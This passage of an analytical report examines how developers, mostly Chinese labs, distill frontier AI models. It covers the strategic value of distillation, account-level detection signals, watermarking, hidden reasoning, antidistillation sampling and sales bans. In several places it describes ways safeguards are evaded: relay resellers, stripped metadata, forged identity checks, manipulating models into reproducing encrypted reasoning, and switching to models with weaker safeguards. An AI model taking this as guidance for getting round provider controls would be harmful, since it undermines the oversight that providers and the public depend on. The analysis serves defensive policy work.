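The main strategic argument for worrying about distillation, which holds regardless of these cases, is that outsiders can't stop a regime from running a distilled model on its own machines. Once the regime has trained a student on a vendor's outputs, it can keep using the student even if the vendor refuses to serve the regime or cuts off its access after discovering how it uses the vendor's model.

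According to Cheung, OpenAI's policies forbid national-security and intelligence uses without the company's approval, and Anthropic doesn't sell to China. But these restrictions often take effect only after someone has used the model. Anthropic says a group it links to Russian espionage used Claude to monitor whether security products detected its malware, and to rebuild the malware when they did, until the company disrupted the operation. The biology section of Anthropic's report describes about 35 research efforts by "adversarial state institutions" in 30 days of traffic, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic says such users routinely get around its controls through relays.

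A regime can often use a foreign model despite a ban, but it can't count on keeping that access. It may want a distilled model mainly as a backup, especially for work that must continue during a war or under sanctions.

Han Shuo, a legal scholar at Xiangtan University whom Cheung cites, proposes that Beijing introduce compulsory licenses, which would let Chinese developers distill foreign models for a set fee even if the foreign companies objected. Such a law could protect Chinese developers in Chinese courts, but it couldn't make an American company keep those developers' accounts open.

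A small student model is easy to run. The code-summarizing model's weights take up about 0.7 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on an ordinary graphics card. For a model as large as Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, the weights alone would take up 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter, enough to fill 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A large state can run that in a data center, but a police station or a ship would have to use a smaller and probably weaker model.

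Once the regime has the weights, the vendor can't close its account or inspect its traffic. Other countries can still restrict the supply of chips, which limits the size of the model the regime can run and the number of people who can use it at once, but they can't switch off a system that is already running. The Russian operator's case suggests that this matters outside China too. A Russian agency that uses DeepSeek's online service depends on a Chinese vendor, but if it downloads the weights, it depends on neither the United States nor China.

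How much the regime gains from copying depends on what it could have run otherwise. Let S be the copied student's score on a task and D the score of the best model that the regime could run without copying. Then:

gain after a cutoff = max(S, D) − D

A regime's gain from a distilled model is the student's score minus the score of the best alternative available to it. The teacher's score doesn't count because the regime has lost access to the teacher. Suppose the teacher scores 90, the student 75 and the best alternative 70. The student is 15 points worse than its teacher, but the regime still gains 5 points by using it. If the best alternative scored 78 instead, the regime would gain nothing from the student.

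Military and police developers gain little from a distilled model's missing refusals, because anyone who holds a model's weights can train its refusals away, whether or not the model was distilled. A student model that learned few refusals, as in many of the experiments, only saves them that step. Distillation lets them put an ability that existed only on a vendor's servers into weights they control. The only other way to get a closed model's abilities in that form is to steal its weights. They don't need either method for abilities that open-weight models already have.

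Developers who hold a model's weights can also train it on secret intelligence without sending that material to a foreign company, which no intelligence service would want to do. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report on Chinese military intelligence for the security company Recorded Future, describes a patent application in which a state-owned defense institute proposed training a military language model on reports from human sources, intercepted signals and other intelligence. The institute could do this with any model whose weights it held, whether or not the model was distilled.

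A student trained on a foreign model's answers might also have less ideological bias than a domestic model, depending on its base model and later training. Haver warns that models built to conform to Communist Party ideology could make the PLA's intelligence analysis less objective. None of the published cases tests whether training on a foreign model's answers reduces this bias.

### How soon a student goes out of date

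A student model doesn't wear out, but its knowledge stops at the date of its training data. The PLA's official newspaper made this point about language models in 2024, according to Haver, arguing that they work like encyclopedias and can't replace current intelligence. An operator can give any model new documents to read, which solves much of this problem for summaries and reports.

Falling behind newer models is harder to avoid. After a cutoff, the regime can't collect answers from the vendor's next model unless it finds another relay. How much this matters depends on the task. A model that describes Java code today will probably still do so adequately in five years, but one that finds software flaws may lose much of its value sooner, because defenders will use stronger models to find and fix the same flaws first.

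### Weapons that don't need a language model

The PLA's procurement requests suggest that much of the AI it wants has little to do with copying Claude or GPT. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many were for technology to detect ships and submarines, combine data from different sensors, or recognize people by their faces or the way they walk. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

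Text from a commercial chatbot won't teach a model to detect a submarine in sonar data. A military needs recordings from its own sensors for that, so a foreign vendor's refusal to help wouldn't make much difference.

Other requests do call for language models or could be met with them. The PLA wanted systems that read news and social media to predict unrest and political tension, and others that help commanders plan. Probasco and colleagues don't count requests by technique, partly because many involve several at once, so readers can't work out from their study how much of the PLA's demand a distilled language model could meet. Their collection also leaves out classified documents and contains no requests for major weapons systems. Still, the study suggests that distillation would help most with intelligence reports, planning, software and cyber operations.

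### Domestic models as the alternative

The PLA already has models for intelligence work that it can run without a foreign vendor's permission. Haver concludes that the PLA and China's defense industry have very likely built intelligence tools on both foreign and domestic models, including those from Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba. The PLA very likely adopted DeepSeek's models quickly in early 2025, and a defense contractor says it has supplied the army with a DeepSeek-based tool for analyzing public sources. Haver is cautious about such claims because sellers have a reason to exaggerate, and finds it unclear how widely the PLA will use these tools or how well they will work.

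The Chinese model ChatBIT shows that a military developer may not need a commercial model as a teacher. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (2024) describes how Zhang, Li and colleagues, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, built it. They fine-tuned Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 100,000 military dialogues they had compiled from online material. ChatBIT did better on military questions than Vicuna, another descendant of LLaMA, which its developers had trained on conversations with ChatGPT.

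The comparison favored ChatBIT because it had been trained specifically for this subject, and the scores measured only how closely an answer's wording matched a reference answer. Even so, specialized data helped more here than imitating a general chatbot, and Meta could not switch the model off.

The armed police have also developed their own system for military command. *艾武大模型+* (Cui, 2024) describes it as a combination of a specialized body of text and carefully designed prompts. The Chinese models available for such systems have become much stronger since then. *Two Loops* (USCC, 2026), a report from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, says that Chinese labs have made advances in design and training that the whole industry now uses.

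Armies may not need to copy foreign models themselves to benefit from distillation, because the domestic models available to them may already contain copied abilities. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and Alibaba has published weights for Qwen 3.5. If Anthropic is right, a military engineer who downloads Qwen 3.5 gets whatever abilities Alibaba copied from Claude into it, without opening a disguised account.

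In the formula above, D should therefore be the score of a domestic model trained without any copying, which no one outside the companies knows. If that model would trail the distilled one by only a few months, as some researchers' estimates suggest, the army gains little for routine work. The gain could still matter in cyber operations, where a few months' lead can decide whether an attacker finds a flaw before the defender fixes it.

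## How do providers detect distillation and make outputs less useful for it?

A provider can try to detect the collection of its model's outputs while it is happening, or change those outputs so that a student model learns less from them. It can also look for evidence of distillation in the finished student, but by then it can't take back the text the distiller has collected. Nearly all the figures on how well these methods work in practice come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have an interest in showing that their defenses succeed.

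### Why a single prompt looks innocent

*Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI), lists common ways to draw out a model's reasoning. A distiller can ask the model to show the steps behind a hard science problem, criticize someone else's reasoning, or explain a grade. The brief adds that all of these requests also have harmless uses, which makes detection difficult. Students ask for worked solutions, and companies that test chatbots ask for explained grades.

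In February, Anthropic gave an example of a prompt it had seen in distillation campaigns. The prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Many businesses might send a similar prompt. Anthropic says the pattern became clear when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

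A single prompt is weak evidence of distillation. Suppose one account in 400 belongs to a distiller, and distillers are twice as likely as honest users to send a certain kind of prompt. By Bayes' rule, seeing one such prompt raises the odds of distillation from 1:399 to 2:399, a probability of about 0.5 percent. Ten independent clues of the same strength would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the probability to 72 percent. But ten prompts from one account are rarely independent, because people who write one prompt in a certain style usually write the next one the same way. A provider therefore learns more from a different kind of evidence, such as a payment record, than from another similar prompt.

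### Signals across many accounts

Anthropic has reported several of the signals in the table, and the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for others. Each signal can have an innocent explanation.

| Signal | Suspicious pattern | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Many accounts share payment details | An employer pays for its staff |
| Network | Accounts connect through the same proxy service | Users want privacy |
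| Timing | Accounts send requests in step | Programs run on a schedule |
| Usage | A new account uses its full allowance at once | A company moves a finished product to a new provider |
| Subject | A huge number of requests cover one narrow skill | A researcher runs a large test |
| Wording | Thousands of prompts follow one template | An app puts each customer's question into the same template |

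Query volume alone is a poor indicator of distillation. According to Lawfare, a law and national-security site, Google cited an attack that involved 100,000 queries to Gemini. Legitimate benchmark testing can take more queries than that.

The strongest signals identify particular people. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and that it used metadata (information about a request other than its text) to trace the accounts to specific researchers at the company. Moonshot used several types of account, which made it harder to recognize the campaign as one operation, but the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's public product plans.

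Proxy resellers make such links harder to find. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so a single account might contain both. The three agencies say Chinese companies also switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that, according to the advisory, their systems also strip identifying metadata from requests.

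Classifiers can detect distillation from the content of requests. Anthropic has trained some to recognize attempts to draw out Claude's reasoning, and it strengthened them when it launched Fable 5. If Anthropic is confident that requests belong to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. When a distiller collects only ordinary answers, the requests contain much less evidence for such a classifier to detect, so the provider has to rely more on account data.

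### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

Distillers are rare among a large provider's customers, so even an accurate detector can flag more honest accounts than fraudulent ones. As an illustration, suppose that a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 95 percent of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the others. The share of flagged accounts that are guilty is:

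(25,000 × 0.95) / (25,000 × 0.95 + 9,975,000 × 0.005) = 23,750 / 73,625 ≈ 32%

If the provider banned every flagged account, it would ban 49,875 honest customers. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent would raise the guilty share of flagged accounts to 70 percent, but the provider would still flag almost 10,000 honest accounts.

Linking accounts helps much more. Suppose investigators can sort the accounts into groups of 20 that share a payment method, and act only if the original detector flags at least five accounts in a group. If the detector's errors are independent, an honest group has about a 1 in 22 million chance of reaching five flags, while a fraudulent group almost always reaches it. The provider could expect no false alarms among the roughly half a million honest groups.

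The errors won't be fully independent in practice. If 20 employees of an honest company do the same unusual work, a detector that wrongly flags one of them will probably flag the rest. Proxy networks also create groups of accounts in which only some of the users are distilling.

Grouping also makes enforcement more effective. Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious traffic to an organization instead of banning proxy accounts one at a time. It reports that Alibaba used two main pools of accounts and quickly moved its traffic to the second when Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts. Some of these accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A shared account therefore shows that two companies used the same reseller but doesn't show that they worked together, and investigators need other evidence to decide which company sent which request.

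### What companies can learn from each other

A distiller can spread its work over several providers so that none of them sees the whole campaign. Anthropic describes a case in which Zhipu collected answers from another American company's model and had Claude grade them. The other company could have seen what looked like a customer solving security puzzles, while Anthropic would have seen requests to grade somebody else's text.

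Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. These could include network addresses or payment details that recur in fraudulent accounts. The White House promised in April to share information about distillation attacks and to help companies coordinate, though Lawfare's writers were "underwhelmed" by the specific commitments. The September advisory also called for sharing across companies, but SecureWorld points out that competing AI companies have no established mechanism for this, and that the advisory doesn't specify who would organize it or what legal protection participants would have.

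Shared lists can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly labels a payment processor or university network as suspicious, other providers may block its users without checking the original evidence.

### Watermarks that survive training

A watermark could supply the evidence that account records can't, namely that someone trained a model on the provider's text. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half at each position, and the model chooses green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. If G of N tokens are green, the test statistic is:

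z = (G − N/2) / (√N / 2)

For text without the watermark, z is usually close to zero.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a student trained on watermarked text learns a weak version of the watermark. With access to the student's weights, they could detect it even when only 5 percent of the training text was watermarked. A model with no such training would produce a signal this strong in fewer than one in 100,000 tests (p < 0.00001).

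The test can detect a very faint signal if it has enough text. If a student model chooses green tokens 51 percent of the time instead of 50, then z = 0.02 × √N, where N is the number of tokens. After about 45,000 tokens, z reaches 4.26, the value for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. The tester must count each repeated phrase only once, because the same words always produce the same division into green and red.

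A determined copier can remove a watermark. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) tested student models that learned from watermarked teacher models and found that targeted rewriting of the training data eliminated the inherited watermark. Correcting the trained student's outputs also eliminated it, with little computing power and without losing what the student had learned. A watermark is therefore most useful against developers who don't know about it or don't bother to remove it.

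Even a clear watermark signal in a student model wouldn't show how the provider's text reached it. If a provider watermarked all its outputs, some would end up on the web, where DeepSeek says its base model picked up OpenAI's answers. A provider could reduce this ambiguity by using a separate watermark key for accounts it already suspects, since text with that watermark should rarely appear elsewhere.

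The provider also has to watermark text before releasing it, so it can't use this method to test for copying that happened before watermarking began. Outsiders can't repeat the test without the secret key. A court or government laboratory could hold the key and run the test, which would give the result more weight than a company's own statement.

A newer approach puts the mark into the reasoning itself. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses language models to rewrite a teacher's reasoning traces. The rewritten traces embed a verifiable signature in any student trained on them and are also less useful for training.

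### Fingerprints and tests of origin

A fingerprint is a hidden response that identifies a model. The developer trains the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, then later asks a suspected copy the same question. This works well if someone has copied the weights, because the copy keeps the response. A distiller who sees only text is unlikely to ask the secret question, so the student model's training data probably won't contain the answer.

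Other tests look for similarities between models' outputs without needing a planted signal. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compared the outputs of a suspected derivative with those of its supposed parent, and used unrelated models to establish how much similarity to expect by chance. On benchmarks with more than 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters, 90 to 95 percent of the test's positive results were correct (its precision), and it identified 80 to 90 percent of the real derivatives (its recall).

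These error rates are for models made by altering another model's weights, for example by fine-tuning. Such a derivative usually keeps many of its parent's text-prediction patterns. A student distilled from Claude or GPT normally starts from a different base model, such as Qwen, so the same test could identify Qwen as the parent and fail to detect the teacher. Similarity scores and a model's answers about its own identity are no more reliable, as the dispute over R1 showed.

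With the main exception of watermarks, current tests of a student model are better at showing that it shares weights with another model than that it learned from that model's text.

### Hiding the reasoning

Because detection is uncertain, providers also try to withhold the most valuable text. The simplest method is to show a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full trace. In Griot's experiment, strong students lost only a little accuracy when trained on good summaries instead of full traces. OpenAI reported that in programming and defensive security work, students trained on exact traces outperformed those trained on high-level summaries, even after some reinforcement learning (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

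However, a model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains that the company sends the customer this reasoning in encrypted form, which the customer can't read. The customer's software returns the encrypted block with the next request so that Claude can read it again.

Claude can read the encrypted block, so a distiller doesn't need to break the encryption if it can get the model to write out what the block contains. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek did this by reusing Claude's reasoning outside the conversation it belonged to. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 30, 2026, describes a campaign against OpenAI's models that began in early July. The operators manipulated their interactions with the models to reproduce the protected reasoning, without breaking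 OpenAI's encryption or entering a database. OpenAI linked a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for this.

Anthropic responded by checking that the customer returns each block with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the request fails, unless the customer has chosen to have the block removed, in which case Claude answers without seeing its earlier reasoning. The check applies to every account that uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. For several other models, including Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts opened since August 31, 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts.

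On some models, Claude can read an encrypted reasoning block only when the request comes from the account that produced the block or a linked account. If Anthropic bans a distiller's account, the distiller can't simply reuse its collected blocks from a new one. The restriction also protects users who accidentally publish a transcript, since the encrypted reasoning can contain private information that they can't see.

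O'Shei writes that OpenAI's system similarly drops the reasoning that followed an earlier message if someone edits that message. Classifiers also check the text a model passes to outside tools, because the model could leak its reasoning there instead of in its answer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes these measures, model training, and investigations of whole campaigns as layers that reinforce one another.

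### How much less the distillers get

Both companies report large improvements. OpenAI measured how often simulated attacks extracted reasoning, while Anthropic estimated how much reasoning actual distillers obtained. The table sets Anthropic's earlier level at 100 because the company reported the change as a ratio.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reasoning from earlier requests | 54.0% of attacks succeeded | 0.2% |
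| OpenAI, reasoning from the current request | 22.9% of attacks succeeded | 0.9% |
| Anthropic, reasoning tokens that distillers extracted | 100 | 1 to 10 |

O'Shei reports the first row as a comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The second row comes from a Chinese news summary, DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), according to which OpenAI tested the defenses with six attacking models. Anthropic's ratio comes from Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic calls the underlying data "early evidence" in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026).

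OpenAI's percentages imply that collecting 800,000 traces, about the size of R1's fine-tuning set, would take a distiller about 3.5 million attempts at a success rate of 22.9 percent and about 89 million at 0.9 percent. The extra attempts would make the collection much more expensive and give OpenAI many more chances to notice it.

But a distiller's success rate may be far above the average from a test, because it can keep using any weakness it finds until the provider fixes it. Anthropic says the unnamed lab that tested thousands of extraction requests on Claude went on to use the few successful techniques in a larger campaign.

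Anthropic's ratio has a different weakness, because the company can count only the extraction it recognizes. Detected extraction could fall because distillers get less, hide better, or move to another provider. The extraction that remains could also still be useful. If the reduction to a tenth or a hundredth applied equally to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 and 15 million would remain, more than the number of examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1.

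### What honest users pay

Anthropic says its new system has a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent and compares its robustness to that of its safeguards against biological weapons, according to *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026). If the rate were exactly 0.1 percent per request and errors were independent, a program that sent 1,000 requests would have a 63 percent chance of at least one wrong block. Anthropic may charge for a blocked request even if the customer gets no response, according to *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (Radar Digital, 2026).

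Preserved thinking creates work for developers who have good reasons to edit a conversation. Many programs shorten old messages to save space, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through a task. Anthropic has added approved ways to do these things. Developers can instead remove the encrypted blocks and keep the program running, but Claude may then write many more tokens, which the customer pays for.

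O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning at all, because customers pay for it and it often gives the first sign that an autonomous agent has stopped following instructions. Without the reasoning, customers may not notice until the agent has done something destructive. This is a serious drawback for companies that supervise their own agents. A provider can still monitor the full reasoning internally, but it doesn't know each customer's business and may miss a mistake that the customer would have recognized. Summaries of the reasoning reduce the problem only if they include the step that reveals the mistake.

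### Changing answers without telling the user

The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends a less visible defense. If a provider suspects an account of distilling, it should "subtly alter responses" to make the collected text less useful for distillation. According to SecureWorld, the suggested changes include shallower reasoning, a different but still correct line of reasoning, and variations in style. The provider wouldn't tell the account holder, because a distiller that knew about the change could move to another account.

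The altered answers have to remain correct to be effective. Distillers often check answers and throw out the wrong ones, as Griot's team did, so inserting errors would mostly just waste the distiller's money. A correct answer with a thin explanation passes the check but teaches the distiller's model less. But the agencies say that Chinese companies have quality-evaluation systems to detect such countermeasures, and a company that compares answers from several accounts might notice the difference.

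A silent downgrade can be worse for honest customers than a ban. In the illustration with 10 million accounts, 49,875 innocent users would get weaker answers and have no reason to appeal. They might blame the model, or rely on an explanation the provider had deliberately made shallower. SecureWorld warns that heavy users may now wonder whether this is happening to them. The advisory says providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes, since a silent downgrade would spoil their tests, but providers would first have to know which accounts belong to them.

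### Reasoning that teaches badly

Researchers have also tried to produce reasoning that remains useful to a reader but harms a student model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) does this one token at a time. Suppose that a student with parameters θ takes a small training step of size η toward a token v. If L is the student's loss on some later task, the step changes it by approximately:

ΔL ≈ η ∇L(θ) · ∇log p_θ(v)

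A positive result means that learning this token makes the student worse at the task. The provider doesn't know which student the distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. If s(v) is the quantity above without η, and p(v) is the teacher's ordinary probability for the token, the provider samples from new probabilities q(v):

q(v) ∝ p(v) × exp(λ × s(v))

λ controls the strength of the defense. Computing a gradient for every possible token would be very slow. But s(v) is also the rate at which log p_θ(v) changes when the stand-in's parameters move in the direction that increases its loss, so the provider can estimate s(v) by comparing the stand-in with a copy whose parameters have been moved slightly in that direction.

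The table uses invented numbers for a sentence in which only three next words are possible.

| Next word | s(v) | No defense | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | −1 | 60.0% | 35.6% | 2.7% |
| "thus" | +1 | 38.0% | 61.2% | 92.5% |
| "gravel" | +1 | 2.0% | 3.2% | 4.9% |

Most of the change is harmless, such as a shift from "so" to "thus". But nonsensical words also become more likely, and over thousands of tokens they can make the reasoning hard to follow. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should judge a defense by the fluency and usefulness of the reasoning as well as the teacher's accuracy. Its method trains a small add-on for the teacher in advance, so the provider can adjust the defense's strength with one setting and doesn't have to run the stand-in for every answer.

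*Answer-then-Edit* (2026) changes only the version of the teacher's reasoning that the customer sees. A small model first reduces the reasoning to a diagram of its main steps. The method then merges some of the steps, and the teacher rewrites the result in more complicated language. The added complexity is meant to make the text harder for the student to learn from while keeping it correct and natural. Human readers would presumably find it harder to follow too. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) also rewrites the reasoning but tries to preserve its information, and tests the effect on students with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

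These methods still have practical problems. *Protecting the Trace*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, criticizes existing techniques for requiring either heavy fine-tuning or a stand-in for the student model. A stand-in may also poorly predict how a very different student will learn.

A more basic objection is that developers rarely stop training a model after imitation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters taught one with 0.5 billion, and the student was then trained with reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that this further training easily defeats the protection.

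This is probably because reinforcement learning needs only some correct attempts to reward. If the defense cuts a student's chance of solving a problem from 50 to 25 percent, the student still has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one correct solution in 16 independent attempts, and training can build on that. To prevent this, a defense would have to reduce the success rate almost to zero, and traces poisoned that heavily would probably be unreadable.

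OpenAI's experiment suggests the opposite, since students trained on exact traces kept an advantage after reinforcement learning. However, the reinforcement learning was light, and OpenAI compared full traces with summaries, not with poisoned traces. A student may find it harder to discover an important step it never saw than to unlearn bad habits. Providers therefore have better evidence for withholding the reasoning than for distorting it.

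### Zhipu's search for a less protected model

A distiller may abandon a model that is well protected, as Anthropic's account of Zhipu shows. Zhipu wanted to improve its model's cyber skills before releasing GLM-5.3. Anthropic says the company's researchers built hacking puzzles from public databases of software flaws and first tried to collect solutions from Fable. Fable's cyber safeguards weakened the results so much that the researchers eventually gave up.

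The employees then moved to another American company's leading model and to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6, which they used mainly to grade the other model's answers. Anthropic says they chose these models because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. This account comes from Anthropic and is favorable to its newest product. It also doesn't show how much of GLM-5.3's ability came from the collected answers.

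Fable's cyber classifiers are designed mainly to stop anyone from getting dangerous help, not to prevent copying. If the account is right, they worked against Zhipu because it needed the same kind of answers an attacker would. They would do little to stop someone from collecting ordinary programming or mathematics answers.

The safeguards also diverted the campaign without ending it. A distiller can choose among several companies' models, so a strong defense at one company may only send it to the next best model, though it still loses something if that model is weaker. Anthropic itself continued to offer one alternative, Opus 4.6, with weaker cyber safeguards than Fable's.

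## Do restrictions on Chinese-controlled companies stop distillation?

American AI companies refuse to serve Chinese-controlled customers, but this hasn't stopped Chinese developers from distilling their models. According to Anthropic, the developers used resellers or bought other people's conversations with Claude. The restrictions may still have made distillation slower or more expensive, but nobody has measured the effect.

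### From location to ownership

OpenAI's ban depends on where the customer is. The company never officially offered ChatGPT in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking requests from there to its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Anyone who could route a request through another country could still get an answer. The suspicious traffic that Microsoft's researchers reportedly noticed came a few months after the block began.

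Anthropic found that Chinese companies were using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, mentions a growing number of such subsidiaries in Singapore. In response, Anthropic extended its ban in September 2025 to companies under Chinese control, wherever they operate. According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), this includes any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in regions where Anthropic doesn't sell.

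Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force Chinese-controlled companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of what their employees want. It also said that subsidiaries could use Claude to build products that end up serving the military, or could distill it to compete with American companies. Only the last of these reasons concerns distillation, so the ban could serve its other purposes even if it did nothing to prevent distillation.

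Indirect ownership can be hard to calculate. Suppose a company headquartered in Hangzhou owns 80 percent of a holding company in Dubai, which owns 60 percent of a software firm in Singapore. Multiplying the two shares gives the Hangzhou company 48 percent of the Singapore firm, less than a majority, but the Hangzhou company still controls the firm through the holding company. Anthropic's rule would probably exclude the firm, because it covers any ownership structure that puts a company under control from China, and majority ownership is only one example. US sanctions law has a similar effect because it treats everything a majority-owned company holds as if it belonged to the parent.

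If the Hangzhou company instead owned 40 percent of the Singapore firm directly and its founders' friends owned the rest, the answer would depend on private agreements about who votes with whom. An AI provider can't easily learn about these agreements, and it may not know the owners' names unless the customer discloses them truthfully.

In 2026, Anthropic added checks on individuals. It can require an account holder to prove their identity when its systems detect signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from China, Russia or Iran. This can catch accounts opened under false names, but it doesn't reveal who will receive the answers.

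### How resellers weaken the bans

Proxy resellers supply access to American models and the means to evade restrictions on their use. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) draws on a profile of this market by the researcher Zilan Qian. Some suppliers provide accounts, others provide foreign phone numbers or ways to pay, and others route requests so that they seem to come from a permitted country. When a model provider demands identification, the suppliers use forged documents or recruit people in low-income countries to pass the check.

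Most of the customers Uren describes are ordinary users, including professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* describes a congressional report that found vendors selling access openly on the shopping site Taobao. The top listings for Claude showed 50,000 transactions and 7,000 repeat purchases. The congressional report also names Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and two leading universities as major customers of services built on open-source relay software.

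According to Uren, users in China pay as much as 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they collect free credits for new accounts and split one subscription among several customers. Some pass off a cheaper model as a leading one. They also sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers, who can use them for distillation.

The ban on ordinary Chinese users may therefore help distillers by sending students and programmers to resellers, who record their conversations and so have more to sell. Lifting the ban would reduce that supply but also make it easier for distillers to open their own accounts, and it's hard to tell which effect would be larger. Buyers of these records also risk getting answers from a cheaper model that the reseller secretly substituted for Claude.

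Even if Anthropic checks a genuine passport from the person who opens an account, it may not learn who uses the account. In one of Anthropic's cases, a single account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them spent about an hour having Claude draft a grant application for poxvirus research at a laboratory associated with a state.

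Shell companies cause a similar problem for the ownership rule. Anthropic says the reseller secretly run by MiniMax has no obvious link to its parent and offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax set it up to collect conversations for training. That is plausible, though a reseller might also leave out Chinese models because its customers can get them elsewhere. The rule covers a subsidiary of MiniMax, but Anthropic could apply it only after discovering the connection.

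A company that buys transcripts doesn't need an account. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought its transcripts from data vendors, which got them from apps and routing services that log what their users write. Those users may live in a permitted country and have passed every check. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) likewise suggests that providers may find direct attacks easier to stop than purchases of third-party conversations. A provider can forbid apps from selling conversations, but it can't see what an app does with its records.

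### Have the bans reduced copying?

Anthropic attributed about 16 million exchanges to Chinese developers in February 2026 and about 190 million in September. Both counts came after the ownership ban, so the ban didn't end the campaigns. But the increase doesn't show that the ban had no effect.

Anthropic may have become better at detecting distillation. If the true volume had stayed the same, the February count would have included only about 8 percent as much of it as the September count. The September count also covers three more companies, but they can't explain the whole increase, because the combined count for Moonshot and DeepSeek alone rose from about 3.6 million to 35 million. Demand may also have grown, because Claude had become better at long programming tasks, an ability these companies wanted to copy.

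Public counts can't show how much the ban reduced distillation, because they don't include what Chinese developers would have collected without it. Collecting 190 million exchanges would mean the ban was a considerable success if developers would otherwise have collected 500 million, but that it achieved almost nothing if they would have collected 195 million.

A provider could test identity checks by applying them to a random half of its suspicious accounts and comparing the volume of distillation in the two halves. But distillers would move their work to the unchecked accounts, so the test would exaggerate the effect. Assigning whole reseller networks to each group would be better, although Anthropic's experience with Alibaba shows that one company may use several networks.

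Resale prices also suggest that people in China who wanted access could still get it cheaply. In mid-2026, resellers were still charging far less than the official price. If the bans had made access scarce, they could have charged more than that price. The low resale price doesn't show how easily a reseller gets a new account, because stolen access keys and the sale of conversations help keep it down.

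The best evidence that American measures have slowed any developer is from late November and mainly concerns measures other than restrictions on Chinese-controlled companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Zhipu didn't immediately respond to a request for comment.

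This is one anonymous account, and Zhipu did release another model, GLM-5.4, that week. It builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and Zhipu says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If the account is right, it suggests that limiting what a model reveals works better than limiting who may use it. Anthropic's ownership ban had been in force for over a year by then, while its strongest protections for Claude's reasoning were only a few months old. But the two approaches overlap, because Anthropic's newer measures included banning tens of thousands of accounts, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

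### Costs for copiers and for honest users

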